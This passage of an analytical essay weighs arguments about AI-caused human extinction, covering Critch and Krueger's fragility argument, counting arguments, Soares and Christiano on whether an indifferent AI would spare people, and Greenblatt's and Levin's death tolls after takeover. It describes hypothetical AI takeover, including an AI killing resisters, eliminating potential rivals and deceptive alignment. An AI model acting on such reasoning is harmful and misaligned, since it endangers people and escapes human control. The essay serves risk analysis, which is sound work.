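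The slower process is also partly intended. Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate machines replacing humanity, an attitude Critch calls successionism. Critch expects these people to grow more powerful as the economy changes, until they die too. This is a better answer to Christiano than the one about board meetings, because an AI can serve its owner faithfully and still help to cause extinction if the owner doesn't mind. The evidence for the percentage is thin, though, since it comes largely from Critch's conversations with colleagues in AI. As one reader replied, people who would strongly oppose extinction also hold most of the world's wealth and political power.

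Another reader asked why anyone would live long enough to die this way. Technology that could run a whole economy could probably also kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident. Critch agreed that a loss of control was the likelier cause of any extinction complete by 2035, and said that the slower process mattered for the years up to 2050. Critch counted the deaths under the 35 per cent if a loss of control came first and a machine economy then killed everyone. This reply makes the probabilities add up, but it doesn't explain how people would survive from 2035 to 2050 with such technology in the world. The more likely a quick catastrophe is, the less likely it is that people would live long enough for slow environmental ruin to kill them.

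Critch distinguishes the machine economy from a human economy of industries that serve people and are of little use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. The proposed remedy is for those industries to gain enough from AI to keep pace. They would then have the money and the motive to lobby for policies that keep their customers alive, in effect making humanity a special interest group. Critch had gone to work on healthcare technology partly for this reason. When a reader asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't, and that avoiding extinction requires keeping some economic or political power. The plan therefore has to work before the machine economy can do without people. Kulveit and colleagues describe another difficulty, which is that the more economic value a limit on AI gives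 up, the stronger the incentive to get round it, especially if other countries don't adopt it.

Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, now favours a more drastic measure, an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and believes that nothing else would bring the risk of extinction down to an acceptable level. Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course. Extinction might follow quickly, through a rogue AI, or slowly, through gradual disempowerment, and Krueger thinks it "could be more likely than not".

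## Does it follow that an indifferent AI would probably kill everyone?

The premise of the fragility argument is that most future states of the Earth are unsurvivable. The conclusion is that a prepotent AI nobody has made safe would probably bring about one of them. This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities are of that kind. It needs a probability distribution, an account of how likely each possibility is. For example, most telephone numbers belong to strangers, but callers usually reach someone they meant to reach, because they don't dial at random.

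Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on such a distribution, but they don't say what it is.

A forum post called *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to show why the omission matters. The puzzle starts with an equal-sided triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and asks how likely a random straight line from one point on the circle to another is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. The answers differ because "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made.

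The same trouble arises with states of the Earth. Suppose a machine economy ends up using somewhere between today's 20 terawatts and 122,000 terawatts, which is as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and that people die out above 21,600 terawatts, where the simple waste-heat model gives 12 °C of warming. With the same physics, the chance of extinction is 82 per cent if every level of power is equally likely, but 20 per cent if every doubling is equally likely, because about ten of the 12.6 doublings are survivable.

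One reader of the post replied that friendly AI goals would be rare on almost any way of counting, so the choice between them hardly matters. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave a comparison from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet legs are common among such creatures, because evolution favoured them. We would need to know whether the process that produces AI favours human survival, and how strongly.

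Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The share of functions that fit those examples and also get most other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Belrose and Pope were attacking a different claim, that training will probably produce AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Their example still shows that a process can reliably reach a very rare outcome. But that network was trained to get sums right. If nobody trains a prepotent AI on anything to do with human survival, survival would have to be a by-product of something else.

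### A planet that is already habitable

Critch and Krueger's comparison with an arbitrarily generated planet assumes that the planet's conditions are chosen at random. They're surely right that such a planet would be deadly, since people could not live unprotected on any of the other seven planets in the solar system. But an AI would start with Earth, where the air, water and temperature already suit people, and would have to change it a great deal to make it deadly. Critch and Krueger mention that someone might think these conditions are easy to maintain because they have lasted as long as humanity has.

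The people who build AI also want to live. This is consistent with the argument, which concludes only that systems nobody has tried to make safe would be lethal, but it is unclear how many real systems would fit that description. A company that trains its AI to obey the law and not to injure customers has made some effort to make it safe, even if the company never thought about extinction.

The best reply on behalf of Critch and Krueger is that the starting point matters less as time passes. If a condition keeps changing in almost any one direction and nothing corrects it, it will eventually cross a limit. Random change will also cross one, but more slowly. If people can tolerate 100 steps of change either way, a steady trend reaches the limit in 100 steps, while a condition that moves one step up or down at random takes 10,000 steps on average.

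People have sometimes corrected harmful changes to the environment themselves. Critch and Krueger note elsewhere in their report that countries signed the Montreal Protocol against CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered, in 1973, that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. If a prepotent AI were causing the change, people could by definition no longer correct it. Machines might hold conditions steady for their own purposes, but they would have no reason to choose the conditions people need. Data centres, for example, might run very well on a colder, drier planet. The reply is good as long as the changes continue, but industry might stop growing or move into space before it crossed a limit.

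Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why an AI might push the world so far from its starting point. They find that random behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The danger comes from a highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal, because the world that best satisfies such a goal may look nothing like the present one. They prove that a safe goal must satisfy

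*I* ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *I* is the amount of information about the designers' real preferences that the AI's goal contains. *D* grows with the gap between a safe result and the result of pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences. *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If *p* is one in a million, *I* must be at least a million times *D*. Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers could not supply enough information and would have to limit the AI's capabilities instead.

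This is a better foundation than a random planet, because it identifies a force that drives the change. But it relies on AI having goals, an assumption Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid. The theorem also assumes that designers can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is, a limitation that Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. A second version lets designers generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The physical limits on human life are much more regular than that. If people can live at 15 °C and at 17 °C, they can live at 16 °C. A designer could describe the safe range in a few lines, though getting a powerful AI to respect it is a separate problem.

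### Adding up the pathways

Whether many unlikely pathways to extinction make extinction likely depends on how the risks are related. Suppose human survival depends on twenty conditions and a prepotent AI has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each. If the risks are independent, the chance that all twenty conditions hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one breaks is 64 per cent. If the risks are perfectly correlated, so that either all the conditions break or none do, the chance is 5 per cent. If no two conditions can break together, the chances add up to 100 per cent.

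Real risks would probably share some causes. Suppose there is a general safeguard, such as a system that monitors air, water and soil and halts any industry that damages them, and it has a 90 per cent chance of working. Each condition has a 1 per cent chance of breaking if the safeguard works and a 41 per cent chance if it fails. The overall chance of each condition breaking is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one breaks is now 26 per cent.

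Correlation makes a disaster less likely but worse. People with power and machinery might cope with one broken condition, such as by purifying their water, but could hardly cope with twenty at once. The chance that three or more conditions break is under 8 per cent if they are independent, whereas perfect correlation gives a 5 per cent chance that all twenty break. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same AI models. They also insist that anyone who predicts extinction, rather than a lesser disaster, has to explain why intervention and adaptation would both fail.

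The arithmetic behind the many-pathways claim is therefore sound, but its inputs are unknown. The claim is a reason not to feel safe just because each pathway looks improbable. Showing that extinction is likely would also require some evidence about how large the separate risks are and how they are related.

### How much care would be enough?

Critch and Krueger leave open how much care it would take for humans to survive a prepotent AI. The two bodies of research they cite, on normal accidents and on highly reliable organisations, support opposite conclusions.

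Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems whose parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen in such systems, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. Critch and Krueger apply the theory to AI, saying that if it turns the whole world into a system of this kind, people should expect catastrophic failures by default.

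Researchers on highly reliable organisations studied settings such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people train constantly and examine small mistakes. On a US carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

These organisations have had a few good decades, which is weak evidence of lasting safety. An organisation with a 6 per cent chance of disaster every year would still have about a one in twenty chance of lasting fifty years without one. Their methods also depend on being able to stop and on surviving mistakes, and nobody could halt a prepotent AI the way a sailor halts a landing. However, Perrow's theory predicts accidents, and most accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island, leave nearly everyone alive.

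### Would an AI spare people if it cost almost nothing?

A highly capable AI could presumably foresee that its industry was about to kill everyone, and might be able to prevent this with little effort. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, doesn't expect it to. In an interview published in December 2025 on the podcast The Great Simplification, Soares restated the fragility argument, saying that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable" because people can live only in a very narrow range of conditions. Soares expects an AI to transform the world because it could achieve most objectives better that way. When the host asked whether even people in the remote Amazon would die, Soares said yes.

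Soares's earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, sets out the reasoning for an AI that is truly indifferent to people and can use more resources.

- Living things contain energy that the AI could use. By Soares's recollection, a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.
- The Sun contains far more energy, but this doesn't protect anyone. If the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze. The AI could also take both, since it would use living things whenever they yielded more energy than it cost to collect.
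- People who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which could be a serious rival. Killing them might be easier than guarding against that.
- Trade would not save people once the AI could turn their atoms into something more useful than a human trading partner. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain are there largely because some people like horses.

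All living things together hold only about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days, so an AI would gain little by taking it. But an AI will give up resources to keep people alive only if it values their survival more than those resources. A strictly indifferent AI places no value on their survival, so unless someone else rewarded it for sparing them, it would not give up even this small gain. It would leave people alive only where doing so required no sacrifice, or where reaching them would take more resources than they were worth. A few people in deep shelters might survive for the second reason, if the AI's industry left them anything to live on.

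Paul Christiano replied that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought an AI that spared people would lose resources mostly through delay, because fast industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate, and keeping the planet livable would slow the AI by more like a month than a year. These figures are roughly consistent, since a month's delay loses about one part in a hundred billion if distant galaxies drift out of reach over something like ten billion years.

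Keeping people alive might take so little of an AI's resources that even a very slight concern for them could be enough for it to do so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on many other things they care about only a little. Other parties might also offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. Christiano therefore put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent.

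Christiano thought strict indifference was less likely to cause mass death than three other things. AI systems at war with one another might grab resources to win. A weak AI might kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of controlling them. Or an AI might want something that happened to conflict with human survival, such as to turn the Earth into a data centre.

Soares accepted that the post doesn't show that AI will be indifferent, and said it was meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared a little might still replace people with an improved copy of humanity, which Soares would count as killing them. The two roughly agree about what a strictly indifferent AI would do, but disagree about how likely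 such an AI is.

### How many people would die?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. The estimate divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
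|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for more than half of the extinction risk, and it is the only cause that depends on the fragility argument. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with full power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of its growth. Greenblatt's estimate is lower than Soares's because Greenblatt thought there was an 85 per cent chance that AI would have at least a small reason to spare people, and an 80 per cent chance that a small reason would be enough.

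An AI that cared slightly about people might still not protect them if it were so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it, or if several AI systems were racing one another and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. It might also never get round to protecting them, as people and organisations seldom get round to their most trivial aims. Or it might keep people in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

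One reader objected that caring slightly about people doesn't mean setting aside a small share of resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a world with people to one without, and still prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt answered that some kinds of caring do lead to setting aside a share. For example, he said, most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, however useful the galaxy was. This is a fair description of people, but it is uncertain whether AI would resemble them in this respect. Greenblatt later became a little less optimistic, giving a 35 per cent chance that AI would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive, and a 75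 per cent chance that trade would give it a reason to, if it cared about such trades.

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI, thinks Greenblatt's middle outcomes are improbable. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and that deaths then rise steeply. He compares this with airliner accidents. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the people on board. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny captive group, an 8 per cent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which AI never takes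 over. If it does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

Levin is probably right that people would resist, but the comparison with air crashes is weak. Everyone on an aircraft suffers the same impact, whereas people are spread across the world, and disasters that affect whole continents often kill an intermediate share of the population. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin's claim that only a small slice of the possibilities would kill about half of humanity is also a counting argument, so it needs a probability distribution over those possibilities, as Critch and Krueger's argument does. And if an AI exterminated people because they resisted, it would be killing them on purpose, even if it had been indifferent to them before.
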